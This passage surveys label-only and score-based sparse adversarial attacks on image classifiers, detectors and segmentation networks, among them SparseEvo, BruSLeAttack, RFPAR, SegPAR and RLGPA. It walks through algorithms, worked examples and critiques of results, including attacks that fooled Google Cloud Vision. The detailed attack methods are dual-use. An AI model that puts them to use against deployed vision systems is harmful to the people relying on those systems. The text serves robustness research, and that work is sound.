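An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't tell whether a change helped until that label changes, so a search that starts from the clean image and changes a few pixels is little better than guessing.

An attacker who sees only labels can get a useful answer from each query by starting from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and restoring original pixels as long as the label stays wrong. He still cannot see how close the label is to becoming correct. In an invented example, the wrong class leads by 0.50, and the attacker tries to restore three groups of 100 pixels. Restoring group A would reduce the lead by 0.45, and restoring B or C would reduce it by 0.20 each. If he starts with A, the label stays wrong and he keeps the change, but the lead is now 0.05, so he can restore neither B nor C. If he starts with B and C, he restores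 200 pixels instead of 100. Scores would have shown him that restoring A reduces the lead most, but the label is the same after restoring any one of the three.

### SparseEvo: restoring pixels with an evolving mask

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduced SparseEvo, which runs this kind of restoration as an evolutionary search. It needs the original image and a starting image of another class, which must be the target class in a targeted attack. A mask combines the two images, with a 1 for each pixel taken from the starting image and a 0 for each pixel taken from the original.

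1. **Initialisation.** A mask of all ones gives the starting image, which the classifier already puts in the wrong class. The program creates a population of masks by setting some random entries to zero.
2. **Crossover.** It combines masks from the population into a new one. This step turns ones into zeros, so it restores original pixels.
3. **Mutation.** It sets a few more randomly chosen ones to zero.
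4. **Fitness.** It builds the image and makes one query. If the label is no longer wrong, the mask is worthless, however narrowly it failed. Otherwise its fitness depends on how far the image still is from the original, and closer is better. A better mask replaces a worse one in the population.

The attacker can compute the distance himself, so he needs only the label from the classifier. The population preserves some information from earlier answers, because every mask in use has already passed the test. But the program does not record which restorations failed. It also never chooses a new colour, so at each position it can only use the starting image's colour, even if that colour is unhelpful, or restore the original pixel.

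Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested SparseEvo against a ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images for each type of attack. Their paper, *RLGPA*, presents a learned label-only attack. The table converts their percentages to pixel counts.

| SparseEvo on ResNet-50 | Query limit | Median pixels still changed | Success with at most 501 pixels | Success with at most 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 2,000 | about 130 | 87.0% | 21.0% |
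| Untargeted | 5,000 | about 115 | 87.5% | 21.5% |
| Targeted | 10,000 | about 1,380 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Targeted | 20,000 | about 350 | 71.5% | 0.5% |

Sparse-RS, the attack by Croce and colleagues, had used the classifier's scores to fool a ResNet-50 on 94.6% of images by changing 50 scattered pixels, half of them within 150 queries. SparseEvo, which uses only labels, succeeded with that few pixels on about a fifth of images, and going from 2,000 to 5,000 queries hardly helped. The two tests used different images and Sparse-RS was allowed up to 10,000 queries, but neither difference is likely to explain so wide a gap. Zhou and colleagues leave score-based attacks out of their query comparison because a list of scores contains much more information than a label. The gap therefore mostly reflects that extra information rather than the quality of the two searches.

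A fairer comparison is with Pointwise, an older label-only attack that greedily tests which changed pixels it can restore to their original values. On the same ResNet-50, in untargeted attacks with 5,000 queries, Pointwise left a median of 0.16% of the image changed, less than SparseEvo's 0.23%, but it got below 1% on fewer images (80.0% compared with 87.5%). In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, Pointwise still left 66% of the image changed, compared with 0.7% for SparseEvo. The evolutionary search therefore helps mainly when the attacker needs a particular class.

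Vo and colleagues describe SparseEvo as competitive with the best white-box attacks of the time, but in Zhou and colleagues' tests its competitiveness depended on the setting. On a vision transformer (ViT), SparseEvo succeeded on 93.0% of images with 0.5% of the pixels and 5,000 queries, compared with 91.5% for the white-box attack PGD<sub>0</sub>. In targeted attacks on the same network, SparseEvo's success rate was 15.5% after 20,000 queries, compared with 41.5% for PGD<sub>0</sub>.

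### BruSLeAttack: remembering which pixels to keep

*BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024), a later paper by the same team, applies the mask to score-based attacks. It replaces the starting image with a synthetic one in which every channel of every pixel is 0 or 1 at random. The attack draws this image once and never changes it, so each position has only one possible replacement colour. For a set of 50 pixels, this divides the number of candidates by $8^{50}$, or about $10^{45}$. As in Sparse-RS, the mask now has a fixed number of ones, $k$, and the attack uses the same losses and greedy acceptance.

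The new part is a weight for every pixel. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. All its parameters start at 1, so no pixel is favoured over another. After each query, the parameter of pixel $i$ becomes

$$\alpha_i = 1 + \left(\frac{a_i + z}{n_i + z} - 1\right) = \frac{a_i + z}{n_i + z}, \qquad z = 0.01.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of rounds in which pixel $i$ was in the old set, the new set or both, plus one if it was in the starting set. $a_i$ is the number of rounds in which the program removed pixel $i$ and the loss did not fall. The program uses $\theta_i$, the pixel's parameter divided by the sum of all parameters, as the pixel's probability. A standard Bayesian update of a Dirichlet distribution would add 1 to a parameter for each observation, whereas these parameters never rise above 1.

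To make a new candidate, the program draws the pixels it will keep from the current set in proportion to $\theta_i$. It fills the free places from outside the set in proportion to $\theta_i M_i$, where $M_i$ is the average difference between the original and synthetic channel values of pixel $i$. If two grey pixels would both turn white, one from 0.1 and the other from 0.9, the first has nine times the chance of the second. The share of swapped pixels should shrink over time, as it does in Sparse-RS. (The printed formula makes it grow, presumably because of a missing minus sign.)

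Suppose the set contains four pixels, A to D, and the program swaps one per round. In round 1 it replaces A with E, and the loss rises. In round 2 it replaces B with F, and the loss falls. In round 3 it replaces C with G, and the loss rises again. The parameters develop as follows:

| Pixel | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.502 | 0.336 | 0.252 |
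| B | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.252 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| E | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Any untried pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The set is now A, C, D and F. The program will almost certainly keep A and C, because removing them did not help. But A's parameter falls each round that A stays in the set untested, so the program eventually tries removing it again. D's parameter is half of F's, so the program removes D rather than F about two times in three. An untried pixel outside the set is about 100 times as likely to enter as E or G, before the program accounts for the colour difference.

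The evidence behind these numbers is rough. If replacing A with E raises the loss, either A was useful or E was harmful, but the program credits A in both cases. When it rejects a swap of several pixels, all the pixels it had removed share the credit. On large images, the record of new pixels that failed also rules out few positions, because a thousand rounds with five new pixels each cover at most 5,000 of the 50,176. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from knowing which pixels to keep.

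### BruSLeAttack against Sparse-RS

Vo and colleagues ran both attacks on ImageNet, with 1,000 targeted attacks (200 images with five target classes each) and 500 untargeted ones. The table gives success rates, and the pixel numbers are rounded.

| Setting | Queries | ResNet-50: Sparse-RS | ResNet-50: BruSLeAttack | ViT: Sparse-RS | ViT: BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 200 pixels | 4,000 | 49.9% | 57.3% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
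| | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| Targeted, 500 pixels | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| | 6,000 | 82.1% | 94.2% | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% | 74.3% | 86.8% |
| Untargeted, 20 pixels | 1,000 | 52.4% | 58.8% | 29.0% | 31.2% |
| | 5,000 | 66.4% | 72.4% | 46.4% | 46.7% |
| Untargeted, 100 pixels | 1,000 | 88.6% | 92.2% | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| | 5,000 | 95.4% | 98.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% |

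BruSLeAttack did better than Sparse-RS in every row, but by very different amounts. Its clearest advantage was in targeted attacks with 500 pixels, where, on ResNet-50, it succeeded about as often with 4,000 queries as Sparse-RS did with 8,000 (89.8%). In untargeted attacks on the transformer, the difference was too small to tell which was better from 500 images.

The differences were smaller on small images. In 9,000 targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 20 pixels, BruSLeAttack had the higher success rate, 66.0% to 60.5% after 100 queries and 90.2% to 89.2% after 500. In untargeted attacks on the same kind of network, with five pixels and 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 86.4% of images, compared with 62.3% for the one-pixel attack.

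These tests also include a transformer, whereas Croce and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. The transformer resisted scattered pixels better than ResNet-50 at every budget, though changing 100 pixels still fooled it on more than nine images in ten. Vo and colleagues suggest that it is harder to fool because some of its early layers already use information from the whole image. They didn't test patches, so the results don't show whether the comparison between the two kinds of attack is different for a transformer.

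Both attacks also fooled a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, on at least some images. With 250 pixels and at most 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack changed the service's top label to a chosen one for all ten images, using between 99 and about 3,800 queries. Sparse-RS failed on five of the ten according to the listed query counts, although the paper's text gives the number as four.

### Which part of BruSLeAttack helps

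BruSLeAttack differs from Sparse-RS in its fixed colours, its memory and its preference for large colour differences. Fixing the colours does not help by itself. When Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS a synthetic image, its targeted success with 500 pixels and 4,000 queries went from 69.3% to 67.3%. They also ran BruSLeAttack without the colour preference, on 500 pairs of an ImageNet image and a target class. These are the success rates after 4,000 queries:

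| Pixels | Sparse-RS | Memory only | Memory and colour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| 200 | 48.4% | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| 300 | 57.6% | 71.6% | 75.6% |

With 100 pixels, remembering earlier answers brought no gain. The whole improvement came from preferring pixels whose colour would change a lot, which the attacker can identify without querying the classifier. With 300 pixels, the memory accounts for most of the advantage. Some of that may instead come from step size, since Vo and colleagues tuned the share of swapped pixels for their own attack and found that small steps worked best. They report no similar tuning for Sparse-RS at these budgets.

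The attack's success depends on the colours in the synthetic image. In targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with ten pixels and 500 queries, random corner colours gave a success rate of 68.2%. Colours from a photograph of another class, as in SparseEvo, gave 62.7%, and colours drawn evenly from the whole range gave 55.5%. Pixle also uses the colours of a photograph, which may partly explain why it needs more queries than Sparse-RS.

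SparseEvo was not competitive either, even after Vo and colleagues gave it scores and a synthetic image and adjusted its crossover. With 20 pixels and 500 queries on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 68.8% of targeted attacks, compared with 90.2% for BruSLeAttack. Its crossover restores original pixels, which helps reduce the number of changed pixels once an attack has succeeded but does not help lower the loss when that number is fixed.

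BruSLeAttack resets its weights for every image, so it needs new queries to relearn what it had learned about the classifier from the previous image.

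## 2024 to 2026: reinforcement learning for scattered pixels

RFPAR (Remember and Forget Pixel Attack using Reinforcement Learning) trains a neural network to place a few pixels, keeps the best image found, then resets the network and starts again from that image. It does this many times while attacking a single image, so it discards what it has learned even more often than BruSLeAttack does.

In the slides for their conference talk, *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Attacks*, Song, Ko and Jung (2024) give two reasons for this design. Attacks that use fixed shapes, such as patches, change more pixels than they need to, and fully training a reinforcement-learning model takes too many queries. RFPAR therefore places separate pixels and stops training each network once its rewards level off.

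### How RFPAR places pixels

The policy is a convolutional network that takes the current image as input. For each pixel it will change, it outputs the mean and standard deviation of five normal distributions, one each for the row, column, red, green and blue values. The program draws a number from each distribution and sets every colour channel to zero or its maximum. A changed pixel therefore takes one of the eight corner colours, as in CornerSearch and Sparse-RS. Song and colleagues chose extreme values because, in their experience, larger changes had succeeded more often.

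The number of pixels per draw depends on the height $H$ and width $W$ of the image:

$$N = \alpha \cdot \frac{H + W}{2}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

For a 224 by 224 image this gives 2.24, or about two pixels. The attack then works as follows:

1. Draw two pixels from the policy, paint them into the current image and query the classifier.
2. Compute the reward and update the network with one-step REINFORCE.
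3. If the reward is the highest so far in this cycle, store it in memory together with the painted image.
4. Return to step 1, always painting on the same image, until the rewards have converged.
5. Reset the network to new random weights, empty the memory and start a new cycle from the stored image.

The attack stops when the classifier mislabels the image or after 100 iterations. If an iteration is a full cycle, RFPAR can change up to 200 pixels.

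The reward for an altered image $x'$ is

$$r = f_y(x) - f_y(x') + s,$$

where $x$ is the image at the start of the cycle, $f_y$ is the probability of the true class, and $s$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. Unlike PatchAttack's reward, it has no logarithm. The extra point for success can't guide the search on the same image, because the attack on that image is over by then. It is more useful against object detectors, where the attack continues after the first object disappears.

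Convergence depends on how much each new reward $r_t$ improves on the best stored reward $r^*$. The cycle ends when

$$\frac{r_t - r^*}{r^*} < 0.05$$

has held three times in a row. Because the test is relative, it works for small rewards as well as large ones. It assumes that the best reward is positive, though. If every draw so far has raised the probability of the true class, $r^*$ is negative, and the formula as printed treats an improvement as a sign of convergence.

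The update changes the policy in a way that suits images. If the policy draws the value $a$ for a column from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \log \pi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

A positive reward moves the mean towards the column just drawn, which also makes the neighbouring columns more likely. Vulnerable pixels tend to have vulnerable neighbours, so this could help the search. Sparse-RS does not favour nearby pixels in this way. However, a normal distribution has only one peak, so the policy cannot favour two distant parts of the image for the same pixel.

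### One cycle by hand

Suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.80 for a photograph of a cat. In each row of the table, the program has painted a different pair of pixels on the same photograph. All the probabilities are invented.

| Query | Probability of "cat" | Reward | Best reward before | Relative gain | Times in a row below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.040 | none | | 0 |
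| 2 | 0.770 | 0.030 | 0.040 | −25% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.040 | +150% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.740 | 0.060 | 0.100 | −40% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.104 | 0.100 | +4% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.104 | −23% | 3 |

The fifth image is only 4% better than the third, so it counts towards convergence, but it still replaces the third in memory. After the sixth query, the program erases the network and starts a new cycle from the fifth image, which has two changed pixels and a probability of 0.696.

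The next cycle might lower the probability to 0.60 with two more pixels. RFPAR never deliberately restores a pixel it changed in an earlier cycle. As with Pixle, a poor choice therefore stays in the image unless a later draw happens to select the same pixel.

### Why the order of pixels matters to a multi-step policy

Song and colleagues first tried a policy that added one pixel per step and learned from the whole sequence. They report that its objective oscillated strongly, and they attribute this to the order of the pixels. An attack that needs ten pixels can place them in 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders. Every order produces the same final image, but the rewards along the way depend on the order.

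For example, suppose that changing pixel A lowers the probability of the true class by 0.3, changing pixel B lowers it by 0.1, and the effects add up. In the multi-step version, the reward after each step was the total drop since the start. If the second reward is multiplied by 0.9, changing A first earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66, while changing B first earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The policy gets different returns for the same altered image, which makes its training signal noisier. One-step learning avoids this because the program changes both pixels at once and gets one reward.

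This problem comes partly from the choice of reward. If each step earned only the further drop it caused, and later rewards counted in full, the intermediate probabilities would cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \left[f_y(x_t) - f_y(x_{t+1})\right] = f_y(x_0) - f_y(x_\tau).$$

Both orders would then earn 0.4. It may not be a difficulty either that many orders lead to the same image, since the policy only has to find one of them. Song and colleagues give no success rates or query counts for the multi-step version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

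Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for building the attack in stages. By the intermediate value theorem, some image on the straight line between the original and the successful one has an intermediate probability for the true class. But in that image, every pixel the attack changes is only partly changed. RFPAR needs an intermediate image in which some of those pixels have changed completely and the others not at all, and they assume that one exists. This assumption is reasonable if the effects of the pixels nearly add up, but it would fail for an image where pixels lower the probability only in combination.

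### Results on six networks

Song and colleagues attacked six ImageNet networks. For each network, they used 1,000 correctly classified images, one from every class. They compared RFPAR with Pixle, ScratchThat and the one-pixel attack. The table gives the results for the two strongest attacks.

| Network | RFPAR: success | L0 | Mean queries | Pixle: success | L0 | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
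| ViT-B | 64.1% | 211 | 613 | 51.4% | 286 | 728 |
| ResNeXt50 | 95.3% | 138 | 442 | 89.1% | 538 | 663 |
| RegNetX-32GF | 88.4% | 164 | 484 | 73.7% | 276 | 705 |
| DenseNet161 | 91.7% | 152 | 464 | 82.3% | 243 | 625 |
| MNASNet | 95.0% | 150 | 442 | 83.7% | 240 | 607 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 86.6% | 213 | 596 | 69.6% | 306 | 769 |

RFPAR succeeded more often than Pixle on every network, by 6 to 17 percentage points, with fewer queries and fewer changes. With 1,000 images, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. ScratchThat succeeded on 38.1% to 65.3% of images and the one-pixel attack on 8.1% to 14.2%. On ViT-B, RFPAR took 80 minutes to attack all 1,000 images, compared with almost five hours for Pixle and more than five days for ScratchThat.

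The L0 figures almost certainly count changed colour channels rather than pixels, since Song and colleagues write that the largest possible L0 depends on the number of channels. If so, RFPAR's averages correspond to roughly 46 to 71 pixels.

The ResNeXt50 row contains RFPAR's best result, but the older attacks probably ran with different settings on this network, so the other rows are a safer guide to RFPAR's advantage. ScratchThat used between 8,367 and 9,418 queries on the other five networks, with an L0 of about 425, but only 1,400 queries on ResNeXt50, with an L0 of 95. The one-pixel attack used 5,100 queries on ResNeXt50 and fewer than 1,500 on each of the others. Pixle's L0 on ResNeXt50 was about twice its usual value.

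All the older attacks also seem to have been given few queries in this comparison. In their original ImageNet tests, the one-pixel attack averaged 25,600 queries, and Pixle, with up to 5,000, rarely failed. Song and colleagues do not state a query limit for any of these attacks, or whether the mean query counts include failures. Their results show that RFPAR is better than Pixle at roughly 500 to 800 queries per image, but the difference might be smaller with more queries. RFPAR's own success rate on ViT-B rose considerably in longer runs.

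### Memory, resets and learning

Song and colleagues also ran RFPAR without its memory, without its resets, and without either. Memory clearly raised the success rate. Resets made hardly any difference without memory but helped when RFPAR had one. The versions did not use the same number of queries, though:

| Mean queries | ViT-B | ResNeXt50 | RegNetX-32GF | DenseNet161 | MNASNet | MobileNet-V3 |
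|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 614 | 529 | 623 | 534 | 461 | 548 |
| Resets only | 662 | 404 | 444 | 404 | 364 | 348 |
| Memory only | 712 | 889 | 820 | 723 | 726 | 659 |
| Memory and resets | 613 | 442 | 484 | 464 | 442 | 596 |

On MobileNet-V3, the full attack used 1.7 times as many queries as the version with resets only, so part of its higher success there may come from a longer search. The comparison between the last two rows is more convincing, because adding resets to memory raised the success rate while lowering the average number of queries across the six networks from about 755 to 507. Song and colleagues explain that a freshly reset network is less likely to get stuck in a pattern that worked earlier.

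The benefit of memory is less surprising, because keeping the best image is a form of greedy acceptance, on which Sparse-RS also relies.

None of these versions tests whether the policy network learns anything useful. One could check by replacing the policy with random positions and corner colours and keeping everything else, including the memory and the convergence test. This would resemble Pixle with two pixels per round and a flexible number of trials. It might do nearly as well, because the policy network has little time to learn. If every changed pixel adds three to the L0 norm, the averages imply about 17 to 19 queries per cycle on all six classifiers. Each new policy network would then get fewer than 20 rewards for an image before the program erased the network.

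However, the network may learn from more than one image at a time. Song and colleagues say that without memory the policy tends to find weaknesses that many images share, which suggests that they train one network on a batch of images. If so, the network gets more rewards than the query count for one image implies. The older attacks work on each image separately, so the learned attack would have an advantage that the experiments do not measure.

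### The case for scattered pixels

Song and colleagues state as fact that scattered pixels are more suitable for attacks than patches. Their classification experiments don't test this, because none of the three older attacks they compare with RFPAR is a patch attack. They describe Pixle, which RFPAR outperforms, as dependent on patches, but Pixle takes only its colours from a patch and applies them to scattered pixels.

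The RFPAR paper leaves PatchAttack out of its comparison and criticises it for changing at least 3% of the image. Results from different papers are mixed. On ResNet-50, PatchAttack with textured patches of 2% succeeded on 99.6% of images, with an average of 983 queries. On the related ResNeXt50, RFPAR succeeded on 95.3%, with fewer than half as many queries and about a thirtieth as many changed pixels. These figures are consistent with scattered pixels needing less area and fewer queries, but PatchAttack succeeded more often, and the networks, colours and learning methods also differed.

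A better test would have RFPAR's policy place a square patch instead of scattered pixels, with the same number of pixels, reward, memory and resets. Any remaining difference in results would then come mainly from the shape of the change.

The experiments also left out Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack, the strongest scattered-pixel attacks available. With at most 150 pixels, Sparse-RS had fooled ResNet-50 on every image after 359 queries on average. RFPAR used a similar number of queries on ResNeXt50 and changed fewer pixels on average, but it failed on almost 5% of images. On a vision transformer, with 100 pixels and 1,000 queries, Sparse-RS had succeeded on 71.2% of images and BruSLeAttack on 73.0%, compared with RFPAR's 64.1% on ViT-B. RFPAR used only 613 queries on average in that test, so the lower rate doesn't prove that it is weaker, but there is no good evidence that it is stronger.

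### Object detection

RFPAR can also attack object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and give each a class and a confidence score. The reward is the total drop in confidence over all detected objects, plus one point for each object whose confidence falls below 0.5. On the MS-COCO dataset, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the attack removed 91% of the objects found by the detector YOLOv8 and 83% of those found by another detector, DDQ, using about 1,250 and 1,530 queries per image. In Song and colleagues' comparison with GARSDC, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm, both attacks lowered YOLO's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, by 0.29, but GARSDC needed 2,691 queries and RFPAR 1,270. Their constraints differed, because GARSDC isn't limited to a few pixels. RFPAR removed 94% of objects in one high-resolution driving video, although mean average precision fell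 by only 0.05. Song and colleagues give the changed area on MS-COCO as 0.02%, which may be a misprint for 0.2%. Their L0 norm of 2,043 for YOLOv8 corresponds to about 681 pixels, or 0.2% of a typical 640 by 480 image.

### SegPAR: one search for each class

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel of an image. In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) adapted RFPAR to this task and found that it wasted queries. Their version uses only the predicted classes, not the scores. Each query still returns a label for every pixel, so the attacker can count how many labels changed and learns far more than from the single label of an image classifier.

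RFPAR searches the whole image, so a few large or easily changed regions can supply most of the reward, and the policy keeps selecting pixels there and rarely elsewhere. SegPAR instead cuts out a rectangle around the area of each predicted class and gives each rectangle to the policy separately. The policy outputs a probability for every pixel of that class and draws positions from this map. Unlike RFPAR's normal distributions, the map can have several peaks. Each class also gets its own reward, based only on the labels in its area.

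The other problem was the reward. The adapted RFPAR counted every label that differed from the previous step, including wrong labels that had become right again. Suppose a change makes 100 new labels wrong, returns 80 wrong labels to their original class and moves 20 from one wrong class to another. The old reward counts all 200 as progress, but the number of wrong labels has risen by only 20. SegPAR's "discrepancy reward" adds one for each newly wrong label, subtracts one for each label that returns to the original class and ignores moves between wrong classes. It gives the correct total of 20. (Both rewards also divide by a constant and the number of changed pixels.)

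Song and colleagues ran the attacks on 100 images from each of three datasets, with at most 1,000 queries and a target of about 5% of pixels. They measured the results by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack and reward | DeepLabV3: Cityscapes | ADE20K | VOC2012 | PSPNet: Cityscapes | ADE20K | VOC2012 | Pixels changed |
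|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.798 | 0.377 | 0.861 | 0.793 | 0.380 | 0.860 | |
| RFPAR, old reward | 0.176 | 0.106 | 0.466 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.529 | 3.9–4.6% |
| RFPAR, discrepancy reward | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.277 | 0.171 | 0.133 | 0.295 | 3.1–3.9% |
| Sparse-RS, old reward | 0.172 | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.153 | 0.121 | 0.536 | 4.8–4.9% |
| Sparse-RS, discrepancy reward | 0.152 | 0.092 | 0.258 | 0.139 | 0.092 | 0.304 | 4.8–4.9% |
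| SegPAR | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.238 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.240 | 2.2–3.5% |

SegPAR did best in every column while changing the fewest pixels. On VOC2012, most of its improvement over RFPAR came from the new reward. On Cityscapes, a set of large street scenes, the new reward alone made RFPAR slightly worse. Song and colleagues suggest that in such large images a random change rarely makes additional labels wrong, so the policy gets few useful rewards. Searching class by class largely solved this problem.

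The table also compares RFPAR directly with Sparse-RS, which the original RFPAR experiments did not do. With the same reward, Sparse-RS did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, RFPAR did better in three, and they tied in one. But Sparse-RS changed somewhat more pixels, so the result is roughly even, and the learned policy was not clearly better than random swaps, at least for this task. SegPAR beat Sparse-RS, but Song and colleagues didn't test random search class by class, so the advantage may come from the division into classes rather than from reinforcement learning.

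Neither of the two problems necessarily affects RFPAR's attacks on image classifiers. A classifier gives only one label, so the attack doesn't have to cover many regions, and it stops as soon as that label is wrong.

### RLGPA: learning which restoration rule to use

RFPAR needs the classifier's scores, but RLGPA, by Zhou and colleagues, needs only the predicted label. Like SparseEvo, it restores original values in a misclassified image. It uses reinforcement learning to decide how many values to restore at once and which to try first. Early on, most changes are unnecessary, so the attacker can remove them in large groups, but later a large group nearly always contains a change the attack still needs.

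The program can take seven actions, each combining a group size with one of three rules for ordering the groups:

- Start with the smallest changes.
- Form random groups and start with those that have the largest average change.
- Start with the groups whose members have the best record in earlier tests.

The usual group contains 0.2% of the values that are still changed, or 20 out of 10,000, and the other sizes are half and twice that. After choosing an action, the program tests up to 32 groups with one query each, restoring the original values in the group being tested. If the image is still misclassified, the program keeps the restored values. Otherwise, it reapplies the changes to that group. After these tests, it forms new groups from the remaining changes and chooses the next action.

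For the third rule, the program gives each value $i$ the score

$$m_i = \frac{n_i^+ + 1}{n_i^+ + n_i^- + 2},$$

where $n_i^+$ counts the successful tests that included the value and $n_i^-$ the failed ones. After a successful test, the value is back to its original and the program never tests it again. For every value that is still changed, $n_i^+$ is therefore zero and the score is simply $1/(n_i^- + 2)$. The rule amounts to trying first the values that have been part of the fewest failures.

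A deep Q-network chooses the action. Unlike the policies in PatchAttack and RFPAR, it estimates the total future reward of each action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network's input is 56 numbers that describe the progress of the attack, such as the share of changes left, the remaining budget and the recent results of each action. The input doesn't include the image or the positions of the changes, so what the network learns on one image can apply to the next. The program therefore keeps the network's weights between images.

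The table compares RLGPA with SparseEvo in Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet tests. It shows the share of images on which each attack fooled the classifier while changing no more than the stated share of values.

| Attack | Queries | Values changed | ResNet-50: RLGPA | ResNet-50: SparseEvo | ViT: RLGPA | ViT: SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 2,000 | 0.1% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 32.5% | 27.0% |
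| | 2,000 | 0.5% | 92.0% | 68.5% | 51.5% | 74.0% |
| | 5,000 | 0.1% | 89.0% | 21.5% | 63.0% | 30.0% |
| | 5,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 72.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Targeted | 10,000 | 0.5% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 49.0% | 14.0% |
| | 20,000 | 0.5% | 75.5% | 29.0% | 73.0% | 15.5% |

RLGPA restores single colour channels, so a limit of 0.1% lets it change up to 150 different pixels, while SparseEvo restores whole pixels and is limited to 50. RLGPA's lead over SparseEvo is therefore partly due to a looser constraint on the number of pixels. For the same reason, the 89.0% in the third row is not directly comparable with the 94.6% that Sparse-RS had reached on ResNet-50 with 50 pixels and full access to the scores.

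RLGPA also did worse than SparseEvo in some tests with few queries. In targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 1,000 queries, RLGPA reduced the changes to under 5% of values on 24% of images, while SparseEvo did so on 90%. With 2,000 queries, RLGPA was ahead, 99% to 95%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a network that improves from image to image. The small groups probably matter too, since testing every changed value once takes about 250 queries even with the largest group size.

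Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of learning much more thoroughly than the RFPAR experiments had. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 images, froze it, and used it to attack 20 new ones. The attack left a median of 165 values changed without training and 23 after training on 40 images, which shows that what the network learned carried over to new images.

An untrained network is a poor standard of comparison, however, because it can keep choosing the same bad action. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared the learning network with simpler ways of choosing actions, using 100 targeted attacks with 2,000 queries each:

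| How the program chooses its actions | Success with at most 1% of values | Mean values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learns during the attacks | 59% | 35.6 |
| Always the third rule, usual group size | 57% | 33.7 |
| Fixed schedule | 50% | 33.5 |
| At random | 46% | 38.0 |
| Untrained network | 21% | 112.3 |

The learning network was significantly better than random choice, but not significantly better than always using the third rule ($p = 0.85$), which requires only a count of failed tests and no reinforcement learning. Forming new groups after every action had a much larger effect. When the program kept its original groups throughout, the median number of changed values rose from 24.5 to 128.

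## 2025 to 2026: irregular patches and strokes

By 2025, scattered-pixel attacks had outperformed square-patch attacks while using fewer queries and changing a much smaller area. Changed pixels can also be grouped without confining them to one square. IMPACT and STROKE build the change from several connected pieces, each described by a few numbers and placed anywhere in the image, so they fall between patch attacks and scattered-pixel attacks.

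### Why a few shapes may be easier to search

An attacker who changes 500 pixels independently has to choose 2,500 numbers, five for each pixel. Drawing 21 straight lines of 24 pixels, each in one colour, covers about the same area with only 126 numbers. ScratchThat had already used curves to reduce the number of choices in this way in 2019.

Having fewer numbers helps only if the remaining shapes are good ones, which depends on how similar the effects of neighbouring pixels are. Suppose that painting a random pixel in a random colour changes the margin by zero on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the effects of different pixels add up. If the effects of any two pixels in a group of $n$ have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effect of the whole group has the standard deviation

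$$\sigma \sqrt{n\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

For 24 pixels scattered over the image, $\rho$ is probably close to zero, so the standard deviation of their combined effect is $4.9\sigma$. Pixels along a line in one colour may have more similar effects. With an invented correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is $13.8\sigma$. An attacker who uses 25 queries to try random groups and keeps the best one gains about two standard deviations, which lowers the margin by about $27\sigma$ with lines and $10\sigma$ with scattered groups.

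The clusters of vulnerable pixels on CIFAR-10 and Square Attack's success with squares are some evidence that neighbouring pixels do have similar effects.

A line also covers pixels that don't help the attack, and the attacker cannot replace them one at a time. Structure should therefore help most when the attacker has few queries but can change a large area, and least when the attacker needs nearly every changed pixel to contribute.

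### IMPACT: several patches of irregular shape

Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, criticise earlier patch attacks for optimising the shape, location, number and content of patches separately. Their attack searches over all four without gradients. To make this manageable, it encodes the patches in a reduced set of numbers, and then works in two phases:

1. Differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack, optimises the mask and the content together. The mask determines which pixels change, and the content is what the attack paints there.
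2. An evolution strategy, which makes random variations of a solution and favours the better ones, refines only the content.

A separate algorithm merges nearby regions into contiguous patches with irregular outlines, so that someone could in principle print them.

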